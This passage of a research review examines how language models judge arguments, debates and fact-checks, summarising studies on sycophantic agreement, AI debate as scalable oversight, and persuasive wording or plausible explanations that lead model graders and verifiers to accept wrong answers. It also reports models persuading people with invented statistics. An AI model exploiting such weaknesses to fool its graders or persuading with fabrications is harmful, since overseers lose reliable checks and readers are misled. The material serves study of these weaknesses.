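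The resemblance largely disappeared on individual pairs. Even GPT-4o, usually the best model, had a macro F1 of only 0.49 in English and 0.44 in German when predicting which argument most people found more convincing, where random answers would score about 0.33. Two judges can have the same overall habits and still disagree about particular pairs. For example, each might change its preference in 4 pairs out of 10, but never on the same pair as the other.

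People disagreed on individual pairs too. All five annotators gave the same answer for only 10% of the pairs, and at least three agreed on 78%. Five people choosing at random among three answers would produce such a majority 63% of the time. Chen and Eger do not report how well a single annotator predicted the majority, so some of the models' apparent failure may come from unstable labels.

The evidence on credibility is less consistent. Chen and colleagues conclude that models give credibility too much weight, because the models accepted most combinations that included it more often than the posters did. But only about 13 replies relied on credibility alone, and posters accepted 31% of those and models 30%.

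*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested six models on vague New Age statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. The models usually favoured the spiritual leader, whereas people in an earlier experiment had found the physicist more credible, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. When Guan rewrote the statements in equally empty physics vocabulary, most models switched to the physicist. This suggests that models do not simply defer to experts. Their ratings seem to depend on whether the speaker suits the wording, which is no better a guide to the truth of a meaningless statement than scientific prestige.

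### The effect of the model's role

Chen and colleagues repeated their test, mainly changing each model's role from the poster to an outside observer who predicted whether the reply had changed the poster's view. All eight models became more likely to answer "no".

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the most. As the poster, it accepted 84% of the successful replies and 75% of the unsuccessful ones, but as an observer it accepted 24% and 17%. Its criterion rose from −0.84 to 0.83, while its d' fell only from 0.31 to 0.23. It gave the same answer in both roles for 41% of the replies, compared with 90% for GLM-4.7, which was already strict as the poster.

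Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster gives in because models tend to agree with whoever is addressing them, and that this tendency is weaker when the model is an observer. People, by contrast, usually expect others to be more easily persuaded than they are themselves. The observer role also brought most of the odds ratios closer to the posters', so some of the differences in the table come from the role-play.

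### Following an argument and winning one

A model that can persuade people may still be poor at analysing what was said. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2026) studied both abilities using 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. Small groups of listeners later heard the debates read aloud by synthetic voices. Listeners who did not know AI was involved reported changing their view 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for those who knew.

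Five professional annotators then picked out the arguments in the transcripts. They scored whether each argument gave reasons, whether those reasons were consistent, relevant and supportive, and how strong the argument was. They also named a winner. Four models did the same tasks.

The annotators' agreement with one another averaged a kappa of 0.86 on the arguments but only 0.41 on the winner. GPT-4o, the best of the models, reached 0.61 on whether the reasons were consistent and relevant, and 0.49 on the winner. So it matched the annotators' combined choice of winner about as well as they matched one another, but agreed with them much less on the arguments than they did with one another. Averaged over all the criteria, no model exceeded about 0.3. Models often reported that a thesis had no supporting reasons when the annotators had found some.

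The models' scores were also less coherent. The annotators chose the side whose arguments they had given more points as the winner 73% of the time, compared with 55% for the models. The annotators called 24% of the debates a draw, while the models almost never did.

de Wynter and Yuan conclude that a model can argue persuasively without understanding the debate. Their evidence is weaker than that, because the models that debated were not the ones that analysed the transcripts. The researchers separated them so that no model would judge its own text, but as a result no single model both persuaded people and failed the analysis. Some of the failures may also be clerical, because two of the four judges often ignored the required answer format. And the judges date from 2024 and early 2025. Cooper and colleagues later found a large improvement in how well models rank critiques, which also requires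 following an argument.

### Defect or merit?

Any difference between models and people is a source of error when a model is used to predict how an audience will react. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) measured how far 1,035 people changed their beliefs after asking a chatbot for everyday advice, then had models predict the changes. The predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, but some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little. A campaign that tested its messages on such a model could misjudge how well they would work.

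These differences between models and people might be an advantage when a model is used to verify claims. Freeborn and colleagues found that concessions and empathy were the best predictors of a delta, while logical reasoning and evidence had a slight negative association with one. If these patterns reflect what changes minds on the forum, a model that responded to arguments as the posters do would judge evidence poorly.

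The differences Chen and colleagues found only partly support this hope. A judge of evidence should ignore words like "certainly" and give little weight to emotion without argument. It should not accept a reply more readily because the original poster wrote "I" a lot. A preference for replies that stay close to the post would filter out digressions, but it could also count against decisive evidence that nobody had mentioned, such as the police log at the Mill Road meeting.

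To find out whether models' differences from people are a merit or a defect, researchers would need claims with known answers. They could write an argument for each side, vary one feature at a time, such as emotion or assertiveness, and show the same texts to people and models. The informative cases are those where a person and a model disagree about whether a claim is true, since one of them must be right. If models were right in 140 of 200 such cases, their independence from human taste would be useful. If they were right in 100, models and people would be equally reliable, and if they were right in 60, models would be missing something that people had noticed. Researchers could start with Chen and colleagues' data, in which about 630 posts defend a factual claim. Fact-checkers could look up many of the answers.

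Asking the models to explain their choices would be easier but less reliable. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), GPT-4o was 18 percentage points more likely to choose the first of two responses when that response was labelled "expert" than when the other one was. The models' written explanations almost never mentioned such labels.

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims with a real citation, an invented one or none. For three models, an invented citation reduced errors on false claims but increased them on true ones. With Claude Haiku 4.5, errors fell by 6.5 points on false claims and rose by 15 on true ones. Anyone who tested only false claims would have concluded that the model was good at spotting bad sources, when it had mostly become more suspicious of true and false claims alike. The study did not include human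 readers, so it does not show whether invented citations affect people in the same way.

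## Does a convincing case lead a model towards the truth or away from it?

A convincing case is evidence for a claim only if the judge finds the cases for true claims convincing more often than the cases for false ones. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strong that evidence is:

likelihood ratio = share of true claims whose case convinces the judge / share of false claims whose case convinces the judge

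Multiplying the earlier odds that a claim is true by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a model reads a case for each of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and is convinced of 60 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones. The ratio is 60/40 = 1.5, so a claim that started at even odds has a 60% chance of being true once the model is convinced. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would mean that a claim is less likely to be true once the model is convinced.

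In Jones and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4.5, the students' switching rates were similar for true answers (76%) and false ones (82%), a ratio of 0.93. People learned which assistants to trust only when they found out after each conversation whether their answer was right. With that feedback, they followed a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%.

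The ratio depends on who judges the cases and who writes them. A doctor and a patient could read the same medical arguments and have very different ratios. If skilled writers wrote cases only for false claims, everyone's ratio would fall.

### Two models arguing before a judge

The most hopeful results come from debate experiments, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. Researchers study debate as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. They hope that debaters will find it easier to expose a falsehood than to defend one.

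Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and three rounds of argument. Software checked the debaters' quotations against the story and marked those that matched as verified.

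Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% when they had no help. People improved from 60% to 88%. One of the two debaters is always right, so model judges sided with the wrong one 24% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 in favour of the right one. When a single adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, model judges were right only 54% of the time and people 78%.

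Khan and colleagues then made the debaters and advisers more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and using another model to choose the one most likely to convince the judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as lone advisers did. The researchers suggest that training had already made the models good at defending right answers and bad at defending wrong ones, so a lone adviser with the wrong answer had the most room to improve.

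Verified quotations account for much of the success. When the researchers removed them, judges became less accurate, both in debates and with a lone adviser. Judges did best with quotations alone. The debaters' prose therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one, even in the experiment most often cited in favour of persuasive debate. Khan and colleagues accept that without quotations a debater could invent a different story and the judge could not discover it. Model judges also sometimes believed quotations labelled as unverified, even after being told not to.

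*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Debate beat a single adviser on every task, but this is a weak comparison because the adviser was wrong half the time. The judge's own unaided answers are a harder comparison, and debate beat them when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate gave a small advantage or none.

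The judge also did no better with debate than with the article itself. This suggests that a fact-checking verifier should read the relevant document when it can, and that debate is more useful when the document is unavailable or too long.

In another version, the lone adviser chose which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary use because chatbots normally argue for the answer they have reached. Judges were equally convinced whether the adviser's answer was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio was about 1. When a second model argued against that answer, judges followed the adviser less often. This made them slightly less accurate when the adviser was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

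People tend to have stronger feelings about COVID-19 than about the plot of a science-fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested 121 claims about the disease, including one that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The 68 human judges were Americans, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o, with access to reference sources, either debated itself or acted as a lone adviser that was right about half the time.

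Debates raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while advisers lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Accuracy fell more among people with mainstream views, from 63.4% to about 56%. They may have been less prepared for an AI system that argued against the evidence because they expected it to share their trust in scientific sources, but Rahman and colleagues did not test this.

The published figures are detailed enough to work out the likelihood ratios:

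| When the judge agreed with the adviser or debater | Adviser or debater was right | Adviser or debater was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hearing a lone adviser | 62% | 39% | 1.6 |
| After hearing a lone adviser | 84% | 63% | 1.3 |
| Before a debate | 63% | 37% | 1.7 |
| After a debate | 70% | 30% | 2.3 |

Talking with a lone adviser made the judge much more likely to agree with the adviser, but the judge's first impression was a better guide to whether the adviser was right than the judge's opinion after the conversation.

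After debates, model judges were about as accurate as people. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, 70.7%. When Qwen judged the same kind of claim with a lone adviser instead of a debate, its accuracy was 19 points lower, little better than chance.

GPT-4o reached 78.5% accuracy when Rahman and colleagues had it imitate a human judge, using that person's background and COVID-19 beliefs. It is unclear why this helped. After debates, the imitations agreed with the people they were based on 66% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o without a persona, so the extra accuracy did not come from copying those people more closely. It is also unclear how much the debates added to what the models already knew about COVID-19, because the main comparison is with a lone adviser and not with a model that answers on its own. Kenton and colleagues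 had found that debate helps much less when compared with a model answering alone.

### Persuasion without an opponent

Most attempts to persuade people involve no opponent in the conversation and no software that checks quotations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested how accurate models' claims are in that setting. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked about political issues with one of 19 models, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

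One of their methods resembled Khan and colleagues' selection of arguments. At each turn the model produced at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade best. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale of agreement. Simply telling the model to give facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. With that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Conversations lasted about nine minutes on average, so to keep up, a listener would have had to check nearly three claims a minute.

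Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate. Selecting for persuasiveness helped judges find the truth when an opponent could answer and the quotations were verified, but it came with more false claims when neither safeguard was present. The comparison is not exact, because the British researchers measured the accuracy of the supporting claims, while Khan and colleagues measured the accuracy of the judge's conclusion.

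False details may even help a persuader. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model that used invented statistics changed more minds than ordinary human arguments did. Some of that advantage could have come from the model's writing skill rather than the statistics. A human opponent might not cancel out this advantage, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaded people better than elite debaters, including four world champions.

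Persuasive wording can also sway models when they act as judges. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that such wording raised the scores 14 model judges gave to wrong solutions to mathematics problems. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording claims persuasively lowered verifiers' accuracy even when the verifiers had the correct evidence, which suggests that they did not rely on the evidence alone.

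### Adding an explanation to an answer

Those two studies used language designed to influence the judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an ordinary explanation has the same effect. Ordinary explanations matter more in practice, because most chatbots explain their answers and developers often use model judges to score the answer and explanation together.

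Cai and colleagues used 180 questions about charts, medical images and photographs that tend to make models see things that are not there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 96 of them wrongly and 84 correctly. The researchers then showed each image, question and answer to 14 models that can read images, six proprietary and eight open. Each model rated the answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The researchers counted the first two ratings as rejections and the last two as acceptances.

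The answer stayed the same and only the accompanying text varied, usually running to 80 to 100 words. For example, one chart showed the GDP per capita of several countries, and the question was which had the second lowest figure at the end. The plain explanation for the answer "Ethiopia" starts at the right-hand edge of the chart, identifies the lowest line as Pakistan's and the next one up as Ethiopia's, and adds that the other countries finish well above both. This sounds like a normal way to read a chart, and a judge can check whether it is correct only by looking at the lines.

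In the other conditions, the text was the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had written while answering, a deliberately persuasive argument, or one of two controls. One control was generic text about having examined the image carefully, and the other was reasoning about a different question from the same field.

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
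| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Reasoning written with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | −0.88 |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |
| Generic text (control) | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| Reasoning about another question (control) | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The rejection rates are averages over the 14 judges. Even without an explanation, the judges missed more than half of the wrong answers. The questions were hard for them, and they got only 52% right when answering themselves. Cai and colleagues also set the models' reasoning to the lowest level available, so the same models might do better with more reasoning.

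A plain explanation made the judges reject fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Discriminability and the decision criterion show which change matters more. If CRR is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and IRR is the share of right answers that it rejects, then

d' = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = (z(CRR) + z(IRR)) / 2

These are the same measures as before, calculated from rejections instead of acceptances. Without an explanation, z(0.424) = −0.192 and z(0.233) = −0.729, so d' = −0.192 + 0.729 = 0.54 and c = (−0.192 − 0.729) / 2 = −0.46. With a plain explanation, z(0.297) = −0.533 and z(0.126) = −1.146, so d' = 0.61 and c = −0.84.

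The judges had become much readier to accept both right and wrong answers, but their ability to tell them apart had hardly changed. Cai and colleagues got a similar result when they calculated both measures for each judge and averaged them. The average c, which is lower when judges accept answers more readily, fell by 0.39 (confidence interval −0.50 to −0.29), so this change is well established. The average d', which measures how well judges tell right answers from wrong ones, rose by 0.04 (−0.16 to +0.26), so the explanations could have made them somewhat worse or somewhat better at this.

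People reacted to a lone adviser in much the same way. After hearing the adviser, the human judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment agreed with it more often, whichever side it was on, and their c fell from −0.01 to −0.66. They were no worse at separating true claims from false ones, with d' going from 0.58 to 0.67.

Explanations also change how informative a judge's verdict is. Without an explanation, Cai and colleagues' judges accepted 76.7% of right answers and 57.6% of wrong ones, so an acceptance had a likelihood ratio of 1.33 in favour of the answer. With a plain explanation, they accepted 87.4% and 70.3% respectively, and the ratio fell to 1.24. A rejection became stronger evidence that the answer was wrong, with its likelihood ratio rising from 1.8 to 2.4, but the judges rejected fewer answers.

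### Why accuracy hides the change

Average accuracy fell from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, depending on the kind of explanation. A developer who looked only at accuracy would probably conclude that explanations were harmless.

This is because explanations led the average judge to accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones. It rejected about 41 of the 96 wrong answers without an explanation and 29 with a plain one. It accepted about 64 of the 84 right answers without an explanation and 73 with a plain one. It therefore made 12 more errors on wrong answers and 9 fewer on right ones, so its total score fell by only 3 answers out of 180. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters became more accurate with explanations, by 1.7 to 6.7 points, even though the share of wrong answers it rejected fell by 8.3 to 10.4 points.

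The cancellation depends on roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If only 11% of the answers were right, the share of true verdicts in PolitiFact's archive, the same rejection rates would give an accuracy of 46% without explanations and 36% with them. A judge tested on a balanced set could therefore do much worse than expected when most of the answers it judges are wrong.

Plausible explanations changed even verdicts that the judges had seemed sure of. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted that answer 36% to 39% of the time once a plausible explanation was attached. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because models do not always repeat their verdicts, but judges accepted only 10% of these answers when generic text was attached instead.

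### What the judges respond to

In the controls, generic text made the judges slightly stricter, and reasoning about another question made them much stricter, so they were not accepting just any answer with text attached. Their verdicts must have depended on whether the explanation supported the answer. They seem to have given too much weight to that support and too little to whether the explanation matched the image.

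In another test, Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones for 11 of the judges, which left them with no visual evidence for or against an answer. Without an explanation, these judges rejected 59.9% of wrong answers and 54.3% of right ones. With a plain explanation, they rejected only 37.1% and 29.6%, so the explanations alone made them far more willing to accept descriptions of images they could not see. The real images did help judges tell right answers from wrong ones, as d' was lower with a blank image in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition.

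Deliberate persuasion added nothing on average. Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each kind of argument contained, and their ratings did not correlate with the drop in rejections. In Chen and colleagues' study of Change My View, models also gave little credit to purely emotional replies. A filter that looks for manipulative language would therefore miss most of the problem, because calm, well-organised explanations are just as effective.

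Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from persuasive explanations of wrong answers. On 70 easier questions, the judges were right 93% of the time when they answered for themselves. GPT-5.4 mini then wrote an intentionally wrong answer to each question. The judges rejected 84% of these answers without an explanation and 77% with a persuasive one. This drop of about 7 points was smaller than the 12.5-point drop on the main questions. GPT-5.4 mini could answer 98.5% of the easy questions, but its rejection rate still fell by about 7 points when the wrong answers came with a persuasive explanation.

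The results held up when Cai and colleagues used another model to write the explanations and when they used a new set of 120 questions about objects in photographs. On the photographs, the judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers that came without an explanation and 57.5% of those that came with a plain one. The rate fell to 50.3% when the researchers drew a red box around the object named in the answer.

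The box has little in common with Khan and colleagues' verified quotations, although it looks like checkable evidence. It shows where an object is, but not whether the object answers the question. If someone asks what is on the table and the wrong answer is "lamp", a box around a lamp on the floor is accurate but irrelevant. In a debate, the opponent could have drawn a box around the right object. A link or quotation in a one-sided post may have the same weakness, because it can be genuine without supporting the claim.

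Some of the official answers may be wrong. When four people checked a sample of 59 questions, a majority agreed with the official answer to 93% of them, so a few of the "wrong" answers that judges accepted were probably right. But the official answers were the same in every condition, so these errors are unlikely to explain why acceptance rose.

### The judges that resisted

Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation. The table compares them with four of the others. In each pair of figures, the first is for answers without an explanation and the second is for answers with a plain one.

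| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in d' | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5%, 67.7% | 9.5%, 10.7% | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1%, 38.5% | 22.6%, 16.7% | +0.50 | +0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6%, 33.0% | 6.1%, 7.1% | −0.28 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4%, 27.1% | 9.5%, 8.3% | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7%, 10.4% | 19.0%, 4.8% | −0.26 | −0.92 |
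| Qwen3-VL-2B | 66.7%, 27.1% | 60.7%, 23.8% | −0.06 | −1.01 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro performed best before seeing any explanation, with a d' of 1.60. Its criterion rose by about the same small amount for plain, persuasive and generic text, so the content of the explanations seems to have had little influence on its judgements.

Explanations did help GPT-5.6 Luna tell right answers from wrong ones. Without an explanation, its d' was only 0.17, close to guessing. Generic text also raised its d', by 0.29, so the content of the explanations can't be the only reason it improved. The extra text may have led it to examine the image more carefully, but that is a guess. Luna was less resistant to explanations on the photographs, where a plain explanation lowered its rejection rate from 75.0% to 70.8% for wrong answers and from 14.2% to 7.5% for right answers.

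Accuracy on the task does not explain which judges resisted the explanations. Gemini 3 Flash answered 74% of the main questions correctly, more than any other judge, but explanations still made it accept more wrong answers. Luna resisted them despite answering only 47% correctly. The open models were the most affected. The share of wrong answers they rejected fell by about 20 points on average, compared with 4 to 13 points for the four affected proprietary models.

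For Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, a fall in d' (the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones) accounts for at least as much of the change as a greater tendency to accept answers. The conclusion that explanations shift only the criterion (the threshold for accepting an answer) comes from an average dominated by open models and may not hold for stronger ones. However, the estimates for a single judge are imprecise because they are based on fewer than 100 answers of each kind.

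### Attempts to correct the judges

If a judge has only become too lenient, a stricter threshold should help. Cai and colleagues tried to make judges stricter by adding a sentence to their instructions. They tested five such sentences on ten of the judges, using persuasive explanations that had lowered the share of wrong answers rejected from 40.2% to 24.4%.

| Instruction added | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
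|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Warning the judges about bias and persuasion made almost no difference. Asking them to be conservative worked best, but it recovered only 6 of the 16 points they had lost. About three quarters of that gain came from two small Gemma models. The other eight judges improved by an average of 2 points, and two of those eight got slightly worse. Anyone who relies on such an instruction would need to test it on the model they use.

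Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict did not solve the problem either. Cai and colleagues tried this with six open models and converted the verdicts to a scale from 0 to 100. Adding a plain explanation to wrong answers raised their average rating by 14.1 points when the judges answered immediately and by 11.5 when they reasoned first. But reasoning also raised the average rating of wrong answers without an explanation, from 55.5 to 61.9. Wrong answers with an explanation were therefore rated higher when the judges reasoned first (about 73) than when they answered immediately (about 70).

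The effect was stronger when the researchers merged the answer and its explanation into a single response, as chatbots normally do, with ratings of wrong answers rising by 20 to 23 points. Judges may find it harder to set aside an explanation that is in the same text as the answer.

A better threshold would have limited value in any case. A judge with a d' of 0.61 and the best possible threshold would be right about 62% of the time on a balanced set. Most of these judges' errors occurred because they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, and instructions about strictness can't change that.

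A developer could also hide the explanation from the judge. This would have done little harm in Cai and colleagues' experiment, because explanations did not clearly improve the average judge's d'. It would not suit tasks where the judge must assess the reasoning itself, such as checking a mathematical proof. It is also difficult in fact-checking when a post states a claim and argues for it in the same sentence, although a system could first extract the claim and check only that.

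Seeing a case against the answer had helped judges in the debate experiments, but none of the five instructions gave the judge one. Researchers could test whether it would help here by attaching two explanations to each of Cai and colleagues' answers, one for accepting it and one for rejecting it. If d' rose, the opposing case would have helped the judges see what was in the image. If only c rose, it would have made them more cautious but no better at spotting errors.

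## How does a model check a claim, and does it use the evidence it is given?

The judges in the image experiments received an answer and everything they needed to check it. A fact-checking system usually starts with only a claim, and it can make a mistake at any step from there to the verdict.

### One claim, step by step

Lin and colleagues tested 16 language models on a complete fact-checking procedure in a benchmark called FactArena. One claim was that Kasper Schmeichel is the son of a professional footballer whom the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted the world's best goalkeeper in 1992 and 1993. The claim is true, and the father is Peter Schmeichel.

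The model first splits the claim into parts that it can check separately, such as who Kasper's father is and whether he won the award in each year, but it may leave something out or add something. Lin and colleagues also used a longer version of the claim, written by a model, which added that people still debate whether those were Peter's best years, given his later achievements and his family's legacy. GPT-4o's list of parts included a statement about how family ties affect career choices in sport, which is not in the claim. Anyone who compares the list with the claim can see an error like this. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods in fact-checking, found that automated systems rarely specify how to construct a checkable claim.

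The next step is to write search queries. FactArena enters the whole claim into Google. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) found that queries based on the parts of a claim retrieved better evidence than the claim itself, and led to better verdicts. The typical error is to miss a connecting fact. A list of award winners would name Peter but not Kasper, so the system may need to find out who Kasper's father is before it can search for the award. If it misses that step, the results are about the right people, but none of them shows whether the claim is true.

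The system then selects passages for the verifier to read. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches once for matching words and once for similar meaning, merges the two rankings, and keeps at most eight passages. A passage that resembles the claim can displace one needed to decide it. Developers can detect this only if they save both the search results and the final selection, and check whether the needed passage was found and then dropped.

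The verifier now compares each part of the claim with the passages. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that verifiers sometimes accepted ambiguous or outdated evidence. For example, if a passage said only that "Schmeichel" was voted best goalkeeper, it could mean either Peter or Kasper Schmeichel, who have both been goalkeepers. A reader can catch this error by checking whether the cited passage settles the point.

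FactArena combines the results by having the model reject the whole claim if any part is contradicted or unsupported. Each unnecessary part therefore adds another chance of rejecting a true claim. If a verifier wrongly rejected 5% of true parts, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly reject 14% of true claims with three parts and 30% of those with seven. GPT-4o rejected the longer Schmeichel claim because it found no evidence for the statement about careers, which it had added itself.

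A system can also accept parts that are true separately but not together. For example, Kasper's father was a professional footballer, and a professional footballer won the award in 1992 and 1993, but the two statements could describe different men. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) found errors in combining parts on every dataset it examined. Studies disagree on whether splitting claims helps overall. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that splitting helps only when the system matches evidence to each part and judges the parts reliably.

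Finally, the model writes its reasons, which may not match its verdict. One claim in Pavlíček and colleagues' test was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model had a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. Its reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. A safety rule then found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

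### How errors combine

Suppose, purely for illustration, that retrieval finds the deciding evidence for 85% of claims, and that the verifier is right 90% of the time with that evidence and 55% of the time without it. Overall accuracy is

0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.55 = 0.765 + 0.0825 = 0.8475

or about 85%. Perfect retrieval would raise this to 90%. A verifier that never misread the deciding evidence would raise it to 93%, so the developer should work on the verifier first. The overall accuracy does not reveal this. Nor does it reveal that about one correct verdict in ten came without the deciding evidence, through luck or memory.

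Pavlíček and colleagues separated these errors in a real system. They tested a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 on 293 claims from AVeriTeC and two Wikipedia-based datasets (FEVER and the harder FEVER 2.0). In one condition, the system searched small collections of evidence that human annotators had marked as relevant. A single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

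Even so, the system was right on only 81% of the FEVER claims, 74% of FEVER 2.0 and 65% of AVeriTeC. Answering "refuted" every time would have scored 66% on AVeriTeC. Of the system's 78 errors, 33 were verdicts of "not enough information" on claims for which it had complete evidence. The model gave that verdict in 15 cases. In the other 18, it gave "supported" or "refuted", and the safety rules overrode it. These rules were meant to block verdicts not backed by a passage, but they lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC by six points.

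When the same system had to search all of Wikipedia or large archives of web pages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and more elaborate search procedures did not restore it. For the Wikipedia claims, the drop came from those whose correct answer was "not enough information", perhaps because a larger collection contains more passages that look relevant. The model was small, and the researchers had used the 293 claims while developing the system, so the exact figures may not apply to other systems.

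### Evidence or memory

A model can base its verdict on the evidence it is given or on what it learned in training. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models could verify many claims without any evidence. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) shows how much this ability depends on the model. Across nine datasets, on a scale where 100 is perfect, the small model Phi-4-mini averaged 69.1 from memory and 76.5 with search, while GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 from memory. But on a multilingual dataset, GPT-4.1 scored 62.8 from memory and Phi-4-mini scored 73.0 with search.

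A model can also present facts from memory as evidence. FactArena gives the model the title and summary of one search result and asks it to list facts that would help check the claim. For the longer Schmeichel claim, OpenAI's o3 listed the three trophies that Manchester United won in 1999. The list is correct, but it may well have come from o3's memory rather than the search result.

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests how much verifiers depend on evidence by removing it. The verifier receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences, gives a verdict, and cites the sentences it relied on. The researchers then delete the cited sentences and ask for a new verdict, repeating this for four rounds. The full evidence supports or refutes every claim, so a verifier that relies on the evidence should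 answer "not enough information" only once that evidence is gone.

If a_0 is accuracy before any deletion and a_1 to a_4 are accuracy after each round, scored against the original label, the three measures are

immediate sensitivity = 1 − a_1 / a_0

end-state retention = 1 − a_4 / a_0

ideal offset = 1 − (a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4) / 4

Higher scores mean greater dependence on the evidence. The name "end-state retention" is misleading, because a high score means that few of the original verdicts stayed the same. The table gives the results for FEVER, with the three measures as percentages.

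| Verifier | Accuracy before deletion | Immediate sensitivity | End-state retention | Ideal offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 54.9 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 75.2 | 98.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2% | 67.0 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 43.8 | 67.9 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training on fact-checks | 96.2% | 10.8 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, training with evidence removed | 95.7% | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

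GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 87% to 39% after the first deletion, so nearly half of its correct verdicts stayed correct without the sentences it had cited. After four rounds of deletion, 22% of them were still correct.

The figures from Deng and colleagues do not support their general conclusion that existing models rely more on memory than on the evidence. After four rounds, Gemini had kept fewer than 2% of its correct verdicts and Qwen fewer than 5%. Even GPT-4o-mini kept only about 1% on a set of scientific claims. Its verdicts lasted longest on FEVER, which contains Wikipedia facts that models are likely to have seen in training.

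The ideal offset can also mislead, because it rewards inaccuracy. A verifier that was always wrong would get a perfect score. This may be why Gemini scored 94.1 on a set of climate claims that it judged correctly less than half the time, even when given all the evidence.

Ordinary training on claims paired with their evidence raised Llama's accuracy from 83% to 96%, but 89% of its correct verdicts then stayed the same under all four deletions. The training included no claims with missing evidence, so it did not teach the model to withhold a verdict. Accuracy alone would be a poor basis for choosing between the two versions, because the more accurate one made much less use of the evidence.

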